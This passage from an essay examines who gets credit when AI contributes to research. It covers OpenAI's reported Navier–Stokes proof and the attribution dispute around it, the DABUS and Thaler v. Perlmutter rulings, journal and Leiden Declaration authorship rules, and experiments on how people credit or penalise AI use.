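*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed "A worried Belgian researcher", points out that de-identified data, which has the user's name and similar details removed, can still contain an original strategy or a sequence of lemmas. Its author has met Buckmaster and sympathises with him, but warns against calling the episode theft and distinguishes three possibilities. OpenAI might have used the confidential drafts, it might have learned indirectly that a particular strategy was promising, or its agents might have reached a similar method independently.

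There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the drafts. The timing makes it possible, since the pair had been using Codex for months before training of the new model began on 28 August. But many thousands of other people's sessions also fit that timing. Buckmaster said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

His suspicion rested largely on the word "forced". Very few people were working on the route through versions C and D, and he did not think a model would find it within days of receiving the problem. However, OpenAI's staff had given C and D to some of the agents from the start. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet that included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's freely available papers, so they could have found the forcing method without Buckmaster's drafts.

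Bubeck told reporters that the two Euler proofs worked by totally different means. Joseph Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported that the Navier–Stokes proof does follow a method similar to the pair's. Even for Euler, "totally different" may be too strong. The section headings of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* run from "A localized oscillation over a smooth Euler flow" to "Choosing the scales and iterating the construction", which sounds like another way of adding ever finer layers. But mathematicians who study fluids often build solutions in layers, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

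The rumour's effect on OpenAI is much clearer. Altman said that the company had tried the problem because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one, and "we were curious if ours could do it too". So the pair's work helped cause OpenAI's proof, even if no draft leaked. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a bug is now enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

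The most likely explanation is that the rumour prompted OpenAI to start, the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied the strategy, and the agents did the substantial remaining work. The agents got from the Euler equations to the full Navier–Stokes equations, which the two mathematicians had not done. TNW lists the facts that would test this explanation: which Codex products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain. No answers had been reported by early December 2026.

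### One name on the paper

OpenAI's paper lists a single author, "OPENAI". The Belgian essay objects that this makes it impossible to distinguish the source of the strategy, the work of the company's researchers and the role of the agents. Somebody chose the problems, organised the groups, selected the useful results and decided when to switch to Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster says he first heard that the model had simply been given the problem, then learned during the call that a whole team had worked on it.

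Bubeck's phrase "very little human input" is defensible in one sense. He says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed to the mathematics. They managed the search, as Edward Pickering did when he chose which stars the women computers at Harvard would study. However, Pickering named the women in his circulars, whereas OpenAI's title page doesn't name even the managers.

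Collective authorship has a precedent in this field. Mathlib's volunteers signed their 2020 paper, *The Lean Mathematical Library*, as "The mathlib Community", though in their case anyone can look up who wrote what.

The company was more generous in other respects. It recognised the priority of Buckmaster and Alpöge on the forced Euler equations and said it did not intend to claim the prize. However, the main text of its announcement names Navier, Stokes and the French mathematician Jean Leray but not Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. The specialists did name them, and Fefferman called them the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," but said he was very happy for Buckmaster.

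The Belgian essay quotes a BBC headline reporting that OpenAI said it had cracked a 90-year-old maths problem in 88 hours. As with Henrietta Leavitt's work on stars, specialists knew whose idea it was, but most readers probably learned only OpenAI's name.

Only one Millennium problem had been solved before this. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman, who solved it, refused the $1 million prize in 2010, partly because he thought the American Richard Hamilton, whose method he had used, had contributed as much as he had.

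### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, reproduced in full in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians value them as a route to understanding. They added that solutions are often rushed out, with no time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, which "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions". The declaration does not mention OpenAI or accuse anyone of plagiarism.

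Buckmaster and Alpöge also published in a rush. Buckmaster apologised for their Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop", and explained that outside pressure had forced them to release it early. But their papers cited the people whose work they had built on, which suggests that haste alone does not explain missing credit.

Tao was an unlikely critic of the companies, since he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before. According to Joseph Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, he now had mixed feelings about it. Tao also worried about the affair's effect on mathematicians. In a passage that Willison quotes, he wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort, so the safest course may be to stop sharing promising ideas. Frederick Taylor thought workmen hid their best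 methods from managers for a similar reason.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports over 7,000 signatures a week later and prints a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that what counts as a valid proof has changed before, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. He added that it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, as it does with human work.

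Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, disagreed for different reasons in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He has early access to some of OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him. He agreed that mathematics faces a crisis, but not that solving problems is merely a means to understanding. For some mathematicians, he wrote, understanding is a means to solving problems, and he did not want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. He did agree that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences of cubes, then differences of those differences, the method de Prony's calculators had used. He found that for nth powers the differences eventually become constant, and discovering this himself helped him understand the idea much better later.

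This disagreement affects who should get credit. If the point of mathematics is to solve problems, most of the credit should go to whoever, or whatever, gets the first proof, but if the point is understanding, a good part of it should go to the people who work out what the proof means. Nguyen and the medallists both expect that mathematicians will have to do this work for AI proofs. Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, calls the backlog technical debt, a programming term for the extra work that a quick solution leaves for later. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Geoff Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians were not learning much from the proof. In the past, journals and prize committees have rewarded the first proof far more than the first clear explanation.

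### Three credits in November

Buckmaster and Alpöge went on to prove that a fluid can blow up with no outside force at all, which OpenAI had left open for Navier–Stokes. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed this on 20 November with two other results, in order of how well people had digested them:

1. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu wrote a proof for the unforced Euler equations that people can read, with heavy help from AI, and had it checked in Lean.
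2. Alpöge and Buckmaster produced the unforced Navier–Stokes proof, also checked in Lean. Tao called it technically readable, with a clear strategy, but in need of proper writing.
3. Alpöge used an internal AI model to generate an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that exists only in Lean.

OpenAI had published its own proof for the unforced Euler equations in September, but Tao did not mention it in his post. He may have left it out because the new proof was easier to read, but the omission means that OpenAI, too, could lose credit for a first proof.

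The unforced Navier–Stokes proof uses a different strategy from the forcing method. It starts from an approximate solution, found by computer, that looks the same each time one zooms in by a fixed factor, and then proves that a true solution lies close to it. This resembles the computer-assisted approach that Thomas Hou and Guo Luo made prominent in 2013, so the credit for this result traces more to them and their successors than to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

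The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and the generalized version covers a family of such functions. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it without first having a written argument that people could follow. Volunteers on the Lean community's discussion site began trying to extract the strategy from the code. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of results connecting number theory to the study of symmetry. If he is right, several generations of number theorists deserve some of the credit, but nobody can say exactly which of them until someone has extracted the strategy.

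The discussion thread was titled "Alpöge Proves the Riemann Hypothesis". A powerful unreleased model had done most of the work on both this proof and OpenAI's. In September the credit had gone to a company, but this time it went to a person. The practical difference was that Alpöge put his own name to the result. Tao noted that mathematicians at least had "a human author to communicate with", which could make the proof's strategy easier to find.

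The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song handled credit differently in a paper they posted on 23 November. The paper gives a method for finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point. The method makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of possible links. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

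This is good evidence of what the machine did because the authors were playing down their own contribution. Merton trusted his Nobel laureates for the same reason. It is weaker evidence about the sources the model drew on, since researchers had been publishing partial solutions to the problem for decades and the model had presumably learned from them. Khanna, Putterman and Song still put their names on the paper, so they will have to answer for any mistakes readers find in it.

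## Who may be named as author or inventor when AI is used

The three computer scientists who wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated their paper's main ideas did not list it as an author, and most journals would not have let them. Patent law in Britain and the United States recognises only human inventors, and American copyright law requires a human author. The reasons differ, and so does the treatment of companies:

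| | What the named party must have done | May a company be named? | Why a machine may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patent | Conceived the invention | No | The law defines an inventor as an "individual" |
| US copyright | Created the work, or employed the person who did | Yes | The law treats authors as human beings throughout |
| Medical journal | Contributed to the work and agreed to answer for it | A group may sign, but its members must qualify | It cannot take responsibility |

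### DABUS and the human inventor

Much of the case law comes from cases brought by the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler. He says that his AI system DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience, devised a food container and a flashing light without him. Since 2018 he has asked patent offices in many countries to accept DABUS as the inventor and to grant him the patents. His lawyer, Ryan Abbott, has argued that naming the system as inventor is honest, because otherwise people will take credit for inventions that a machine made.

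The US patent office refused in April 2020 to accept an AI system as an inventor, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). American law defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something. The court held that this word ordinarily means a human being, and found no sign that Congress had intended anything else. Each inventor must also sign an oath or declaration. An oath was also required in 1858, when it kept Ned, an enslaved blacksmith, from getting a patent on a machine he had conceived.

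In Britain, Thaler stated on his application forms that he was not an inventor and claimed the rights because he owned DABUS, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). The court ruled unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person and that owning the machine gave Thaler no right to apply. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) quotes Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, as saying that the appeal did not concern whether advances generated by machines acting autonomously should be patentable. He also suggested that Thaler might have done better by claiming to be an inventor who had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

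Neither court investigated whether DABUS had invented anything. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) explains that the British patent office took Thaler's statements at face value and that the judges thought this entirely proper. So the cases are poor evidence of what the machine did. Thaler built and ran it, and an examiner who looked closely might have found that he deserved more of the credit than he claimed.

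### What a person must contribute to a patent

The Thaler cases left open the more common question of how much a human inventor must do when AI helps. The US Patent and Trademark Office first answered it in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), using a test that courts apply to decide whether several people are joint inventors. A person had to contribute significantly to the conception of the invention, make a contribution that was not insignificant compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what was already well known. The office applied the test to every claim in the patent, even when one person had worked alone with an AI system.

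Under that guidance, presenting a problem to an AI system was not enough to make someone an inventor, although a prompt carefully written to draw out a particular solution might be. Recognising that the output was useful was not necessarily enough. Someone who designed or trained a system to solve a specific problem might be an inventor of what it produced, but someone who only owned or supervised the system was not.

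In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew all of this guidance. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) states that the joint-inventor test only determines credit between people, so it does not apply when one person works with AI. The ordinary test of conception applies instead, and it requires the inventor to have in mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". AI systems count as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they "generate ideas".

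A case cited in the 2024 guidance shows the difference. VerHoef was designing a dog harness and realized he needed a way to connect its cord to the dog's toes. Lamb thought of one. The court held that VerHoef was not the sole inventor, because Lamb's solution was a significant contribution. If a chatbot had made Lamb's suggestion, the 2024 test would still have required VerHoef to show that his own part in the claimed harness was significant. The 2025 test would require him to have had the complete harness clearly in mind, and the office accepts that inventors may use other people's ideas to get there. He would probably get the patent alone, with credit for an idea that would have made a human helper his co-inventor.

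The 2025 guidance does not explain what happens when AI supplies the entire invention. Someone who reads the finished answer on a screen has a complete idea in mind, but has arguably learned it rather than conceived it. The courts will have to decide, since such guidance does not bind them. They may see few such cases, because the patent office presumes that the people named on the form are the true inventors. It usually has only the applicant's word, as it did with slaveholders who might have sworn falsely that an invention was theirs.

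The US patent office also refuses to let applicants claim the filing date of a foreign application that names only an AI tool as inventor. South Africa granted Thaler a patent on one such application in 2021 without examining who or what had made the invention.

### *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*

Thaler brought a similar case over copyright. In 2019 he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as the owner. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, he later said he had neither prompted the system nor edited the image. The US Copyright Office rejected the application because no human had made the picture.

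In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register an image that listed an AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett looked at how the rest of the law uses the word. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children after the author's death. A transfer needs a signature, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. Because machines have no lifespans, families, signatures or intentions, she concluded that the Act requires a human author.

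Millett conceded that none of these features is essential by itself. Authors need not have children, and in the nineteenth century married American women were recognised as authors even though the law forbade them to own the copyrights in their books. She argued that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human.

Millett also relied on history. The Copyright Office had had a written rule requiring a human author since 1973, before Congress passed the present act in 1976. CONTU, a national commission on new technology, agreed. Its *Final Report* of 1978, in a passage the court quotes, compares the computer to a camera or a typewriter, an "inert instrument" that can do only what someone directs it to do. That is a poor description of the agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result in 2026, but the change in technology doesn't affect Millett's argument, because she used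 the passage as evidence of what Congress meant in the 1970s.

The last argument was that copyright exists to encourage people to create things for the public's benefit, and that a machine doesn't respond to the promise of royalties. Millett acknowledged that this might change someday, citing Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and left the problem to Congress.

On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. The court gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), people on both sides of the debate had wanted the court to take the case and clarify the law.

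The ruling is narrow. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. Millett wrote that works made with AI can still have copyright, provided the author is "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Thaler did all three. With a commercial system, a company creates the model and a customer uses it, and the court did not have to choose between them.

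Some critics think this makes the human-author rule nearly meaningless. Wolters Kluwer's commentary on *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the ruling but expects its practical effect to be "thin", since a human name on the form will often be enough. Blaszczyk (2025), in *Posthuman Copyright*, argues that the rule is unlikely to protect human authors, and that copyright has failed to protect their interests for more than a century. By contrast, Motoarca, writing in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, argues that if anyone is entitled to copyright in a work made by AI, it is the AI, but favours leaving such works free for everyone to use for now.

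### How a company becomes an author

Thaler had one more argument. If a company can be an author, he asked, why not a machine, or at least the machine's employer?

American law has let companies be authors since the early twentieth century. In the nineteenth century, employees often kept the copyright in what they wrote unless they had agreed otherwise. For example, the playwright Dion Boucicault won a case in 1862 over a play he had written while working for a New York theatre. Courts then began to favour employers. In 1903 the Supreme Court upheld a printing firm's copyright in circus posters. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes saw no difficulty in the firm owning designs that its employees had made at its works. His opinion, which became famous for holding that advertisements can be art, does not name the employees who designed the posters.

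The Copyright Act of 1909 made this a rule by defining "author" to "include an employer in the case of works made for hire". Under the current act, the employer is "considered the author" and owns all the rights, which last for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

US copyright law reassigns credit, at least in the legal record, by making a company the author of work its employees create for it. Ownership alone would have let the company sell the work. American employees also generally have no legal right to be named on what they make for an employer. A firm whose staff write a manual may put only its own name on the cover, whereas a patent must name an inventor such as Ian Shanks even when his employer owns it.

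Thaler claimed that the Creativity Machine was his employee, so he should be "considered the author" of its picture. The Copyright Office replied that he had no contract with the machine. The trial court held that the machine had never had a copyright to pass on. On appeal, Millett relied heavily on the word "considered", which she read to mean that a human always creates the work first and the law then instantly transfers author status to the employer. She reasoned that if Congress had thought companies were really authors, it would have written that they "are" the author.

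The result is sensible because the employer's claim depends on the employee's, but one word is weak support for it, especially as the 1909 act had simply included employers among authors. The result also affects OpenAI, which named itself as the only author of its Navier–Stokes paper. A company can be the legal author of whatever its staff wrote, but it can't get copyright in passages that a model wrote with no human contribution to the wording. Copyright never covers the theorem itself, only its expression.

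### Cameras, dice and prompts

Zvi Rosen, a law professor, argues in *The Future Was Then: The Recurrent History of AI Authorship* (2026) that the question of AI authorship is less new than it looks. According to a summary by the blogger Buteau, Rosen treats generative AI as a case of "mediated authorship", in which something between a person and the finished work shapes the result. Cameras and player pianos raised the same problem, as did the composer John Cage's use of chance to decide what the audience would hear. The law has repeatedly separated the person's choices from the machine's output and protected only the choices.

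The leading case is about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. In 1884 a lithography company that had copied it argued that the picture had no author, because a camera merely records what is in front of it. The US Supreme Court sided with the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, because he had posed Wilde and chosen the costume, the draperies and the light. Sarony seems to have left the working of the camera to an assistant. The court's reasoning gives authorship to the person who made these decisions, not to whoever handled the equipment.

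The first attempts to register computer-generated works date to the 1950s, according to Audible's *Zvi Rosen on the History of Copyright in Computer-Generated Works* (2025). The Copyright Office listed "computer authorship" among its three major problems with computers in its report for 1965 (Bridy, *The Evolution of Authorship*, 2016). The office asked whether the work was basically a human being's, with the computer only assisting, or whether the machine had conceived and carried out what would normally make someone an author.

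Sixty years later the office gave much the same answer in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025), and recommended no change in the law. It concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over current systems to make the users authors of the output. One of its examples is a prompt for a cat in spectacles and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system chose the cat's breed, colour and expression, which the user hadn't specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. In the office's view, writing more prompts doesn't make the user an author, because the user is still choosing among results whose details the system filled in.

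People do keep copyright in their own writing or drawing that remains visible in the output, and in the way they select, arrange or alter the material. The office had already applied this principle to a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. Its author, Kris Kashtanova, kept the copyright in the text and the arrangement but not in the individual pictures, which an image generator had made.

Jason Allen is the hardest case for this approach. He used at least 624 prompts to produce *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and sued after the Copyright Office refused to register the picture without a disclaimer for the AI's part. Allen plainly worked harder than someone who takes a snapshot, which gets copyright automatically. The office would reply that copyright rewards control over the expression, not effort. That is legally sound, but someone who takes a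 snapshot without looking hardly controls the expression either, so the continuity Rosen describes may exist partly because courts stopped looking closely at how much control photographers have.

### Why journals require someone to answer

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a few papers listed the chatbot as an author. One was an editorial in a nursing journal, and the journal later removed the name. In February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and disputes, responded that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. COPE added that a tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement because it is not a legal entity.

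The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) adopted the same position that year. Its general rule requires an author to contribute substantially, help write or revise the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. A language model arguably meets the first two requirements, but it cannot meet the last two, because nobody can question it about a suspicious figure five years later and expect it to bear the consequences. Human authors must disclose any use of AI, describing help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with analysis in the methods section.

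One objection is that journals publish papers by people who have died and can't answer for them. But a dead author accepted responsibility while alive, or at least could have, and the surviving authors can usually speak for the work. The stronger objection is that the rule makes authorship a worse record of who did what. If a model had the main idea and a professor checked it, the byline shows only the professor. Editors have in effect decided that readers should use the author list to see who is responsible, and look elsewhere in the paper to learn where the ideas came from. CRediT, the standard list of contributor roles, does not fill the gap, because it describes only what the human authors did.

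### The Leiden Declaration and open credit for AI

Mathematicians took up the question in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 14 colleagues published on 2 June, three months before OpenAI's announcement. The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who helped write it, told Sloman (2026) in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that he had never seen so much debate over such a short text.

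The declaration asks mathematicians to do four things about credit:

1. Disclose any automated tools in a separate section of the paper.
2. Take sole responsibility for the proof and the citations.
3. Make an active effort to find the earlier work that made an AI-assisted result possible, and say so plainly if they cannot.
4. Keep credit, as well as responsibility, for human beings.

The third rule is the most original. Most rules on AI require authors to report the tool, but this one requires them to trace the people whose work is behind the tool's output. Models trained on published mathematics often return ideas without citing their sources, and under the declaration the user should supply the missing citations. OpenAI's announcement would have had to name Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa under this rule.

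It would take a lot of work to follow, though, and would sometimes be impossible. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, expects AI proofs to multiply until credit for human contributions is diluted whatever anyone does, and sees nothing in the recommendations to stop it. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people lose track of sources too. Someone can forget a conversation and later "independently" rediscover the idea. He compares this to a language model that has the conversation in its training data. He excuses neither, and says he always thinks twice before discussing a current project.

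The fourth recommendation is harder to defend. It states that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". This is true of ImageNet and Mathlib. But if authors follow the first recommendation and disclose that a model produced the central idea, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did, readers will give the model some credit, even if people keep all the responsibility.

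Others have proposed crediting AI openly. Donal Khosrowi, Finola Finn and Elinor Clark argued in *Diffusing the Creator* (2023) that generative AI's output comes from a collective, which can include the user, the developers, the people whose work trained the system and the system itself, and that each should get credit according to its part. Fang and Lee (2025), in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, draw on that framework for four questions about a piece of writing: whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI, how much effort they put in, whether they steered the text towards a definite aim, and how directly the AI's words ended up in the final version.

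These questions would give sensible answers for an essay, but they work less well for the people who supplied the training data, because nobody can measure their individual shares. The Leiden group worries that crediting the machine prominently will make those people even less visible. The risk is real, because a newspaper with space for one name will probably print the model's.

### Experiments on who gets the credit

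Rules determine who may be named as author or inventor, but readers and employers decide for themselves who deserves credit. Experiments on how they decide have produced mixed results.

In October 2018 Christie's sold a blurred portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500. A French group named Obvious had made it with a neural network and signed it with part of the formula used to train the network. Much of the publicity credited the AI. Some of the code came from a young programmer, Robbie Barrat, who had put it online and got none of the money.

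Ziv Epstein, Sydney Levine and colleagues used the sale as the starting point for *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). In their first study, people who saw the AI as more human-like assigned it more responsibility for the picture. This was only a correlation, so in a second study the researchers randomly assigned participants to read a story that described the AI either as a tool that an artist used or as an agent that created the work. Participants who read about an agent gave less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had built the system. So describing a model as a creator in a press release can shift credit from the person who used it to the company that made it.

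In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll ran four experiments with 4,439 participants in total. People expected others to think less of them for using AI at work, and participants did judge employees who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who got help from other sources or none. In a hiring task, managers who did not use AI were less keen on candidates who did, while frequent users preferred them. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job, which suggests that it may fade as AI use becomes ordinary.

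In *People Reduce Workers' Compensation for Using Artificial Intelligence*, Jin Kim, Shane Schweitzer and colleagues report a series of experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Participants paid workers less for using AI, even when the quality of the work was the same, because they thought the workers deserved less credit. Most of the experiments used imagined situations, but the effect also appeared when participants set real payments for gig workers. It was weaker when an employment contract made it harder to cut someone's pay, so freelancers are the most exposed to these cuts.

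Fang and Lee's review of earlier research reports that writers are far less likely to disclose or credit help from AI than help from a person. They cite *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), by Fiona Draxler and colleagues, which reports two experiments, with 30 and 96 participants. People did not feel that they owned text an AI had written for them, yet they mostly did not name the AI as an author when they published it. They were more willing to credit a ghostwriter they believed to be human.

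Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz found a similar pattern in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), a survey of 155 office and professional workers. Respondents consistently gave an AI partner less credit than a human one for the same contribution. Their answers concerned hypothetical work and were not obviously wrong, since a person, unlike a model, may need credit to get the next job.

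Describing AI as an agent moves credit away from the human artist, and using AI lowers a worker's standing and pay, but people who write with AI give it little credit. The studies used different tasks and measures, so nobody can say which effect is largest. The findings conflict partly because the people judging are in different positions. The artist's audience and the worker's employer are judging someone else, while the writers are deciding how much of their own credit to give away. In Kim's experiments, the employer kept the money saved by paying workers less, and none of it went to the AI or the people who trained it.

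Fang and Lee cite research showing that writers conceal their use of AI because they expect readers to judge them for it, and the experiments on regard and pay suggest that those writers are often right. The patent office, the Copyright Office, the journals and the Leiden Declaration all rely on people to report what AI did, but people who report it honestly may lose regard or pay.
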